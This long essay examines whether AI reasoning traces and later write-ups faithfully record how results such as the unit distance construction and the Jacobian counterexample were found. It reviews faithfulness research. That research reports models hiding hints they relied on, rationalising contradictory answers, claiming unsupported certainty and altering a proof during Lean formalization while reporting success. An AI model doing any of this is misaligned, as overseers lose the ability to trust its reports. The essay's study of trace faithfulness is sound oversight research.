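An expert's account of the difficulty fits this order well. In the remarks of Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains why a mathematician could easily miss the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and use more and more primes. Sawin calculates that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whatever the field, so there is no sign that increasing the degree would help. The model finds the same obstacle on page 28 of OpenAI's trace, where it writes that "the degree cancels", and the idea of fixing a prime, which gets past the obstacle, comes in the next paragraph.

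### Two unnecessary complications

The model's proof is more complicated than it needs to be in two respects. If the trace shows how the model made the choices that complicated it, that is better evidence of how the proof was found than a coherent argument, which anyone could write from the finished proof.

The first complication is that the proof uses 3-towers, in which each field's degree over the starting field is a power of 3. Alon and colleagues found 2-towers a little simpler to write down. They say the reason for the model's choice is unclear, but point to one line in the trace about possible "nuisances" with 2-towers that disappear with 3-towers. 2-towers do pose a difficulty, because the proof starts from fields that are real in every embedding, and a step of degree 2 can destroy this property, as adding i does. The steps in a 3-tower always preserve it.

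That line shows that the trace agrees with the model's final response, but it is weak evidence of when the model first had the thought. The final response, as OpenAI prints it, already gives a reason for choosing 3: it "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues", where "dyadic" refers to the number 2. Anyone rewriting the trace with the final response at hand could easily have added a matching remark about nuisances.

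An earlier passage is harder to explain as a later addition. On page 50 of OpenAI's trace, the model sets out a concrete plan for a 2-tower. The plan starts from a field obtained by adding one square root, uses a classical result about such fields to get enough generators, and then chooses the splitting primes. The final response contains none of this and starts from a field of degree 3. To invent the passage, an editor would have had to work out a different construction and then leave it out of the proof. That is still possible, because someone who had seen the simplified proof would have known that 2-towers work. But it would have taken much more effort than adding a line about nuisances.

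The second complication is that the model uses many primes. Sawin realised after reading its proof that one is enough. The trace does show why the model used more. With one prime and two choices for each pair of factors, there are 2^f combinations to divide among as many as H^f classes. If H is 2 or more, the pigeonhole principle guarantees nothing useful. The model identifies this problem on pages 54 and 55 and adds primes until 2^t is greater than H, where t is the number of primes.

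Sawin solves this by using powers. For a pair of factors P and P̄, he allows P multiplied by itself a times and P̄ multiplied by itself k − a times, for every a from 0 to k. This gives k + 1 choices for each pair instead of two, and k can be as large as necessary. In the example with 101, k is about 7.6 × 10^17. The model already allows higher powers on page 6 of the trace, when it describes Erdős's construction. But when it considers a single prime on pages 54 and 55, it chooses only between the two factors in each pair. Sawin notes that powers make no significant difference when the field is fixed. That may be why the model did not return to them, though the trace does not give that reason.

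This makes the explanation for the many primes better evidence than the line about nuisances. The explanation depends on a calculation that runs through several pages, and it includes a missed opportunity that became visible only after Sawin found the shortcut. Still, the final response shows that the model used many primes and compared 2^t with H, and a skilled editor could have reconstructed the worry about one prime from that comparison.

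A third mismatch between the two documents concerns the class number. The proof has to show that it grows no faster than H^f. On page 46 of the trace, the model considers an estimate based on a theorem by Hermann Minkowski and rejects it because it seems to produce an extra factor that would ruin the argument. It turns to more advanced methods and still treats that factor as a problem on page 52. Yet the final response uses Minkowski's theorem, with a more careful count in which a factorial cancels the extra factor. A writer working backwards from the proof would be unlikely to have the model reject a theorem the proof relies on.

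### What the nine mathematicians inferred

Only three of the nine individual comments in Alon and colleagues, those by Shankar, Gowers and Wang, refer to the chain of thought. The other six authors base their conclusions on the proof, the history of the problem and their own experience. The nine authors' agreement on how the model succeeded is therefore only partly evidence about the trace.

Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the construction because it required several unlikely things of one good mathematician:

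- spending significant time on the problem;
- seriously trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed;
- expecting other number fields to be worth a long exploration;
- knowing enough class field theory, the theory behind the towers, to recognise that existing results would finish the job.

In Bloom's view, the model met all four conditions through exceptional patience and wide technical knowledge. The trace is consistent with this, since the model returns to number fields after many failures. However, "patience" may not be the right word, because the model may have had no competing tasks.

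Daniel Litt similarly suggests that specialists may have become attached to a wrong belief about the answer, or that the solution may have needed ideas from an area they did not know. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that if the same group of experts had set out to find a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. If she is right, the rare step was deciding to look for a counterexample. Bloom's later experience gives this some support. He and Sawin were in a group that used similar techniques to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

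Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests otherwise. He did look for a counterexample, using families of number fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to explore. He suggests that AI systems may be able to work on such difficult approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed. His attempt shows that deciding to look for a counterexample was not enough, though it was too brief to refute Wood.

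Timothy Gowers imagines a series of hints, of which the first is to look for a counterexample and the second is to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to use fields of increasing degree with prime ideals of bounded norm, which roughly means keeping the primes small while the fields grow. Gowers thinks the whole list is probably short, much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related distinct distances problem. The model had all three ideas by page 8 of the trace but needed another thirty pages to see that the third could work, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising the value of an idea it had already written down.

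Gowers also sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searches through possible hints less efficiently than people do. The abridged text is poor evidence about efficiency, because an inefficient search would show up mainly in failed attempts, which may have been cut.

Arul Shankar identifies two changes of perspective in the proof. The model fixed the primes and varied the field, whereas Erdős did the reverse. It also used a tower of growing degree, where number theorists more often study families of fields of the same degree. Shankar regards the first change as familiar in parts of number theory and the second as much less common, and he calls the proof very "human". He says the crucial idea arrives in the paragraph on page 39 that begins "Suppose optimistically". But the model had already reached that idea on pages 8 and 28 and moved on, which complicates his description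 of a model that moved quickly through ideas until it reached the right one.

Two passages in OpenAI's trace bear on Victor Wang's view that the model used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. On page 47 the model refers to "Hajir-Maire/Koch type theorems" that allow chosen primes to split, and on page 49 it writes that there should be a theorem of the required form and lists several possible names. The model seems to have remembered that a result existed but not who proved it or its exact statement. This supports Wang's view, at least for the work of Hajir and Maire, and fits recall better than reading from a paper. But the trace could look the same if an editor had removed a search result.

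Noga Alon makes no specific claim about how the model found the proof. He says his colleagues offer several reasons why AI tools might be better than people at finding such a construction, and leaves open whether readers will fully agree with them. His main point is that the model succeeded where many excellent researchers had tried and failed.

### Could someone have faked it?

One argument for trusting the trace is that it would be very hard to fake. It contains more than a hundred pages of technical mathematics, much of it about approaches that fail. They fail in ways that experts recognise, and the mistaken estimates are plausible. A team of specialists would need a long time to fabricate all this, and they would have to think to include clues such as the abandoned 2-tower and the rejected use of Minkowski's theorem.

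This is a good argument against invention by people, but it is much weaker against invention by a model. OpenAI had a system that could produce the proof itself, and such a system could presumably write a hundred pages of plausible failures easily. Still, OpenAI says the document was rewritten from a real chain of thought, and the text gives no strong reason to doubt this. A more likely problem than complete invention is that the rewriting changed particular reasons or made the model look more careful than it was.

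The pages after the breakthrough contain signs of this. At first the model assumes that many of its combinations of ideals correspond directly to numbers. The pigeonhole principle guarantees only that many combinations share some class, so the assumption does not follow. Comparing ideals within one class repairs the gap. OpenAI's trace sketches that repair on page 43, but both before and after the sketch it uses the faulty count while calling it "provisional". On page 46 it describes the count as "the naive principal count rather than the final argument".

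A model in the middle of a search normally can't predict what its final argument will be. The warnings about the wrong count may refer to the repair the model had sketched three pages earlier, but a rewriter who knew the outcome could also have added them to a raw trace that used the count with confidence. The proof would be the same either way, but our judgment of the model depends on whether it identified a gap and worked around it until it could close it, or relied on a false claim for several pages before correcting it.

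Epoch AI's 2025 study of o3-mini-high shows what mathematicians can learn from raw traces that nobody has reworded. Most FrontierMath problems have a definite answer that a computer can check, but the mathematicians also judged how the model reasoned. They found the model extremely knowledgeable and quick to recall relevant theorems, but its success did not look like simple memorisation. It relied heavily on intuition, often using guesses without proving them. They also found it less rigorous and less creative than a professional, and sometimes oddly repetitive.

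A lack of rigour did less harm on those problems than it would have on the unit distance problem, since a lucky guess can produce a correct number but not a complete proof. The model behind the unit distance proof is also much newer and stronger, so the old findings do not describe it. They do show what rewriting a trace can hide. Unproved guesses and repetition are easy to see in raw text, and they are among the first things a rewriter would tidy up. The unit distance trace carefully labels uncertain claims, which suggests a cautious model, but the raw text might not give that impression.

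### Order and cause

The unit distance trace probably preserves much of a real search. Its steps fit the proof without matching it too closely, and it includes approaches that the proof does not use. If the rewriter kept the original order, the model wrote down the decisive idea twice before pursuing it.

Even a perfect record of that order would not show why the third attempt succeeded. On page 39, the remark about length 1 in every embedding comes just before the breakthrough, and it removes the obstacle that had stopped the model on page 8. The remark may have caused the model to continue. But the model might already have been inclined to return to number fields, and might have found another way past the obstacle without it. It might also have arrived at the construction through internal computation that it did not write down, with the remark serving as a justification. Each of these explanations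 is consistent with the same text. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change or remove the remark and let the model continue from that point many times, which requires access to the model and to the raw trace.

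## How convincing an account written afterwards can be

According to OpenAI, the unit distance trace came from a real record of the model's work, even if someone rewrote it. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped refute the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, no chain of thought came with the announcement. Readers who had not seen the discovery soon wrote their own accounts of how one could arrive at the result, and several are convincing.

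### A counterexample that anyone can check

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It has a polynomial inverse, because the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it.

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around a point. Where it is not zero, the map keeps nearby points apart and can be reversed locally. In the example it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Many people claimed to have proved that it must, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but Monash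 Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that each attempt contained a subtle error.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X. It takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by working with fractions. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer, but Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls it a "tedious but simple calculus exercise".

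*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a proof dated the day after the announcement and checked by computer in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean. It also covers every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. None of these checks depends on how Alpöge and Claude found the map, so the result would stand even if every published account of its discovery were false.

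### What Alpöge and Anthropic have disclosed

The counterexample in Alpöge's post was only 216 characters long. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* recounts that in the same post he thanked one friend for asking about the problem and another, "fable", for working during the World Cup final. The friend who asked, University of Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew, told Fortune that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

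The only later detail known from the company is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes a different result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. During that work, a staff member who is not a mathematician sent Claude messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The footnote adds that a similarly encouraging prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. It doesn't give the prompt or the number of attempts, or state whether Alpöge suggested what kind of map to look for.

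Anthropic released Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the proof of the zeta result, along with detailed transcripts of the process. The explanation was written afterwards, but readers can compare it with the transcripts. Outsiders have neither for the Jacobian counterexample.

Asking Claude afterwards doesn't show how the counterexample was found, because a new conversation normally starts without the text of earlier ones. Claude can only infer a route from the published map, as anyone else could. When Cook asked it a couple of days after the announcement what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the counterexample, Claude replied that the problem was still open.

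Such inferences can still sound confident. On the forum Hacker News, j2kun quoted a chat in which Claude said an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin was "almost certainly" the starting point for the counterexample. Vitushkin's example uses division as well as multiplication, so it does not refute the conjecture itself. Claude may be right about the connection, but it had no record to support "almost certainly", and another forum member quoted its admission that it could not remember doing the work. A third reader still found the chat more illuminating than a mathematician's explanation of the result, because it seemed to address how the map was found.

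### A route rebuilt from the answer

Another Hacker News user went further and tested a route. In SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the aim was to make up for the missing chain of thought (CoT). The procedure had four steps:

1. SonOfLilit showed the counterexample to one Claude Fable session and asked it to write a guide to finding the map without giving it away.
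2. A second session, which had not seen the answer, tried to follow the guide.
3. If the second session succeeded, SonOfLilit asked the first to remove details. If it failed, SonOfLilit showed the first session a progress report from the attempt and asked it to work out where the second had gone wrong and revise the guide.
4. SonOfLilit repeated this until a guide worked, and stopped because it was time to sleep, though a simpler guide might have been possible.

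The main hints read like a sensible plan. The search should avoid some standard reformulations of the problem, which make a simple example complicated. It should look in three dimensions, because two probably offer too little room. It should look for a map that sends three points to one, because two-to-one maps cannot work. Finally, it should combine two steps with Jacobian determinants x and c/x, where c is a constant. Determinants multiply when maps are combined, so the result has determinant c. Each step either breaks down or becomes irreversible at x = 0, so the search has to repair the map there.

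The first session wrote the guide by looking at the answer, though a reader could easily mistake it for the line of thought that led to the discovery. Before July nobody knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions, or that it would be so simple that the standard reformulations would not help. Because the guide rules out the wrong directions in advance, it leaves out much of what made the problem hard.

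SonOfLilit's procedure tests whether a guide leads a model to the map. It never compares the guide with Alpöge's conversation, so it would keep a false history as readily as a true one if both led to the answer. A workable route is therefore almost no evidence that anybody took it, because a capable model can produce one either way. SonOfLilit does not claim to have recovered the original reasoning, and warns readers that the explanation is by a non-mathematician. The successful run doesn't include a chain of thought either, since Anthropic hides those from users.

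The experiment is more informative about how much help is enough. Fable reached the counterexample with these hints. If much vaguer hints also worked, it would be more believable that the original prompt contained little mathematics.

### Explanations written for understanding

Mathematicians also worked backwards from the map, usually without discussing how Claude found it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, begins by explaining why the formula looks miraculous. Its determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. This is some evidence that the search used mathematical structure, but it doesn't identify which structure.

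Tao, whose post appeared on his blog What's new, then builds the map from something familiar, the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial L = az + bw by a quadratic one, Q = cz² + dzw + ew². The product is a cubic.
2. Most cubics have three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as L, with the other two forming Q, so three pairs give the same cubic.
3. Multiplying L by a number and dividing Q by the same number does not change the product. To remove this freedom, require the resultant of L and Q to equal 1. The resultant is a formula in their coefficients that is zero exactly when L and Q share a root.
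4. Because L and Q now have no root in common, a small change to the cubic leaves it clear which root belongs to L. The multiplication can therefore be reversed locally.
5. Keep only the cubics whose z²w term has coefficient 1. The pairs that remain form a three-dimensional set, and polynomials in three free coordinates describe all of it.

Multiplication written in those coordinates is Alpöge's map, apart from simple changes of variable. The three points that the map sends to the same point correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic into factors. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for the last step, which works for only one of the three types of slice he considers.

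This gives Mathew a story of a kind, but it is about why the counterexample exists rather than how it was found. Tao calls the post a "digestion" exercise and says that he tried to minimise the number of miracles. He also discloses that he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot. His aim suits an explanation but would make a record of the discovery less accurate, because a real search may well have depended on lucky coincidences that an author who already knows the answer can leave out.

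Other mathematicians asked how one might have found the map. Van den Essen has worked on the problem since 1985. In September he wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, and he set out to show how it could have been found without AI.

Van den Essen starts from x + x²y + x³z and tries to make it the third formula of a counterexample. It factors as x(1 + xy + x²z), and no map with a polynomial inverse can contain a formula that factors, so any two companion formulas that make the determinant constant would give a counterexample. He assumes that both companions are linear in z and takes the simplest option at each choice. The conditions on the determinant eventually leave a few unknown numbers, which he solves for. The result is Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

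The derivation needs only undergraduate algebra and contains no failed attempts, so it makes the counterexample look almost easy to find. But van den Essen explains that he got the first polynomial after a former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed out that the third formula of Alpöge's map factors. This reminded van den Essen of a simpler polynomial, x + x²y, which he then extended. Without this explanation, the note could pass for a record of discovery, and the rule of taking the simplest option would look like good judgement, although van den Essen knew that a solution of roughly this form existed.

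Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Speyer with another explanation, based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, and extends it to higher dimensions. By autumn, readers could choose between five possible starting points: multiplication of polynomials, tangent lines, a formula that factors, Vitushkin's example, and two maps whose determinants cancel. Some of these may be the same mathematics in different words, but they give different accounts of what Claude or Alpöge thought of first, and probably at most one of those accounts can be right.

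### A paper and a formalization that differ

An account can also differ from its source even when its author has the source at hand. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a large group of AI agents reached the solution on 5 September. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean.

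*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the argument in OpenAI's paper and describes two mismatches in detail. Readers unaware of them could take the code as confirmation of the argument.

One lemma in the paper is about solving an equation for an unknown function when its derivative in a fixed direction is known. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of the known function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both proofs break the functions into waves and use one extra derivative to cover a division by small numbers. To make the sum over all the waves converge, the paper's proof uses three more derivatives and the Lean proof uses four. The Lean theorem is weaker, so it doesn't establish the lemma as the paper states it.

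The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be identical, where both versions need a bound on a term involving pressure. The paper's bound relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, and depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses a simpler case of that theorem together with another inequality, which makes its bound also depend on how sharply that difference varies from place to place.

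Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check does not guarantee that the paper is right, though they do not say that it is wrong. They also explain how mismatches between a written proof and its Lean code arise. An AI system formalizing a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but it cannot check whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

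For example, they gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled would have thought that the false proof had passed. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate individual steps of written proofs, likewise treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original claim.

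This method has the same weakness as SonOfLilit's procedure. Both keep revising a text until it reaches a known result, and neither checks whether the revisions have changed the reasoning.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They say the task is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. Experts can still compare one paper with one formalization, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from GPT-6 Astra.

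These mismatches only weakly support OpenAI's suggestion in the Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs. They affect particular estimates, and the overall construction could be the same in both documents. A more ordinary explanation is that the formalizing model replaced some steps with ones that were easier to prove in Lean. The simpler case of the Riesz transform theorem would fit this explanation well, since it follows easily from a standard description of the operation.

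Either explanation weakens the claim that the published documents record the argument the agents found. A different model produced the formalization afterwards, so a step that appears only in the Lean code may have played no part in the discovery. The paper may be closer to the agents' work, but it is also a write-up. The group that solved the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, and someone or something had to turn the useful part into a paper. The mismatches show that an AI system can alter an argument while reporting success, though not that the argument changed when the paper was written. Establishing that the paper preserves the original argument would require comparing it with the messages.

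### How people report their own discoveries

People also give convincing but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment they describe, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to set one cord swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually did this himself. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most of them did not mention his hint when he asked how they got the idea. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging through trees.

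In some of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people who had only read about an experiment guessed the same causes that its participants reported. This suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that participants often rely on a general theory of what would cause such behaviour, instead of observing their own thinking. Such a report can be correct if the theory happens to fit, but an outsider could have written it, just as outsiders wrote routes to the Jacobian counterexample.

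The best-known account of a mathematical discovery was also written long after the event. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré recalled stepping onto a bus at Coutances, in Normandy, nearly three decades earlier and realizing, with no apparent preparation, that the transformations in his work on Fuchsian functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Supplements to a prize essay that he submitted in 1880 use this connection, which confirms roughly when he had the idea, but no document from the time confirms that it came to him as he boarded the bus.

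For *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), Jacques Hadamard built on Poincaré's account and asked other mathematicians how they worked. Most described vague images rather than words, and Hadamard thought much of the work was unconscious. If he was right, even an honest mathematician who writes down a discovery as a series of steps has to construct those steps from thinking that didn't happen in steps.

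Mathematical papers avoid the problem by leaving out how the result was found. Journals require a proof and references, and an author may present the ideas in whatever order is easiest to follow. Readers don't consider this deceptive, because they know that a paper isn't a record of the discovery.

### Whether AI traces should meet a higher standard

Critics do ask more of AI companies than this convention requires. Nobody demanded van den Essen's rough notes before accepting his derivation. It would be unfair to doubt a theorem because an AI company withheld the trace, when a human author can withhold the same information without comment.

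The case for asking companies for more than an account written afterwards is that more can depend on what they claim. Little usually depends on a mathematician's story about having an idea on a bus. A company may use a story about one prompt and no human help as evidence of what its product can do, and governments and customers may act on it. People who make such claims in other fields have to show their records. A drug company, for example, cannot submit a researcher's memory of how the patients did instead of trial data.

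Companies can also meet the higher standard more easily than people can. Software can automatically save a model's prompts, tool calls and working text, whereas Poincaré could not have kept a transcript of his thoughts. A human author can answer questions years later from memory and notes, however imperfectly, but a new session of a model has no memory or notes of the work unless the company saved the text and supplies it.

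The standard for a document should therefore depend on how it is presented. An account openly written afterwards, such as Tao's, needs only to be correct and clear. If a company offers a text as evidence of how a model found a result, it should be able to produce the record behind the text. If it can't, readers should give the text about as much weight as a memoir.

A raw trace has one advantage over any memoir because the model generated it before the answer was known. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that what people say while working on a problem is generally more reliable than the explanations they give later. A trace can still misstate the reasons for an answer. But researchers can change a chosen sentence in it and see whether the model still reaches the same answer, which they could not do with Poincaré.

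## Testing whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model generates each new token from all the text before it, including the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can therefore stop it partway through a trace, change the text so far, and let it continue. If the change alters the answer, the answer depended on that text. If the answer stays the same, the text may only have described a result the model would have reached anyway.

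Outsiders cannot do this with the unit distance trace, but researchers have run such experiments on other models, mostly with much easier questions. Their results help distinguish the claim that a model needed its written text to reach the answer from the claim that the text means what it appears to mean. A model can need its text even if a reader would misunderstand how the model uses it.

### Planting a hint

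Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the trace. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and a faithful trace would mention it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this type by Turpin and colleagues. The prompt contained worked examples that biased a model towards a particular answer. The model's answers shifted in that direction, but its written explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the examples. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

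That figure gives a rough idea of how little a reader learns from a trace that mentions no hint. Suppose a model that has used a hint leaves it out of the trace 80% of the time, and a model that had no hint never mentions one. The likelihood ratio for a hint, given a trace that mentions none, is 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8. A reader who initially put the probability of a hint at 50% would lower it only to 44% after reading the whole trace, whereas reading the prompt would show whether there was one.

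In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined where in a reasoning trace an unmentioned hint has its effect. They chose 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint, given as a professor's supposed opinion, made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each problem, they took one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence, placed the first part under the same question with the hint removed, and had the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The model also questioned its reasoning less when given a hint, writing "Wait" 30% less often.

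A mathematical hint could work in the same way. If someone had told a model to look for a counterexample, the model might spend more of the trace on constructions and give up on them less readily, and every sentence would look like the model's own idea. The prompt that OpenAI printed rules out such a hint for the unit distance problem.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It replaces each trace that fails the hint test with three dots. If the model's answer changes, it counts the trace as faithful, because the answer depended on the text. This is a reasonable defence of the trace as part of the computation, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the model had outside help, because the trace still leaves out the hint.

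Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour in ordinary questions because planted hints are artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", whose correct answers must differ, and asked each of 15 models every question ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. It usually also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one response, the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

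The proportion of pairs with a systematic contradiction ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Some contradictions may arise simply because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs, the responses used the same facts and differed only in their argument. The same test could be applied to a conjecture and its negation, by giving a model each version separately and checking whether it argues just as fluently for whichever answer the wording favours.

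### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Four other tests change the trace itself. The table lists which results would support faithfulness and which would count against it.

| Change | Supports faithfulness | Counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for an answer | The answer changes, so the missing steps mattered | The answer stays the same, so the model had settled it earlier |
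| Insert an error and let the model continue | The model follows the error, or notices and corrects it | The model carries on as if the error were not there |
| Reword the trace | The answer stays the same, so the meaning carries the information | The answer changes, so the exact wording carried something readers cannot see |
| Replace the trace with filler, such as dots | Accuracy falls to what the model achieves with no trace | Accuracy stays higher, so the model can do useful work without writing it down |

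Lanham and colleagues ran all four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. The effect of cutting them short varied greatly by subject. On algebra word problems, the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the answer was already determined and the model was writing an explanation for it.

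In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They stopped each model at many points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They also gave the text so far to another model and asked which answer, if any, the text had reached. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers were often correct near the start, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began close to chance and improved as the trace grew. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the answers read from the text. The mismatch was larger for GPT-OSS, so even on hard questions a trace can lag behind what the model could already answer.

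Inserting an error into a step tests whether the model uses that step. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, and the model then calculated 6% and chose the nearest wrong option.

Jia and Mu did this on a larger scale with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The model relied more on the text already written when the problem was harder for it. An inserted error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These figures do not isolate the effect of difficulty, because only the arithmetic traces had altered numbers. But altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic, while misleading sentences did so only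 6.5% of the time in school arithmetic.

A correct answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu used another model to tell these cases apart. It classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the correct continuations as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded its instructions. The distinction matters in mathematics because a capable model should catch mistakes. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning resisted the errors more than the other models, and counting changed answers would make such a model look less faithful for catching mistakes.

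Even when editing a step changes the answer, the test may overstate how much the model originally relied on that step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small Qwen model chains of invented facts. Replacing one step in the text switched the answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal values at that step, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases. The model can reread an edited sentence, so editing the text gives an upper estimate of its reliance on the step.

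Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference in Lanham and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that a rewritten trace can still keep the content that the model used. However, their rewriter had not seen the question, so it could not steer the text towards the answer, as someone who knew the finished proof might.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots used as filler did not improve accuracy. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common tests. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters did benefit on some artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped it count variables, and none helped with arithmetic. In four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%,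 while lists of animals or colours reduced it almost to zero. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also reports gains across several tasks and models, which grow with the amount of filler up to a point. Some recent models can therefore do useful computation while writing text unrelated to the problem, though filler still helped the Qwen model less than ordinary written reasoning did.

### Unjustified steps in competition mathematics

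Multiple-choice questions are a long way from proofs. Arcuschin and colleagues came closer with problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, and tested one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of three companies. They looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, in three stages:

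1. They kept only the responses with the correct final answer.
2. A model picked out the steps on which the written argument depended.
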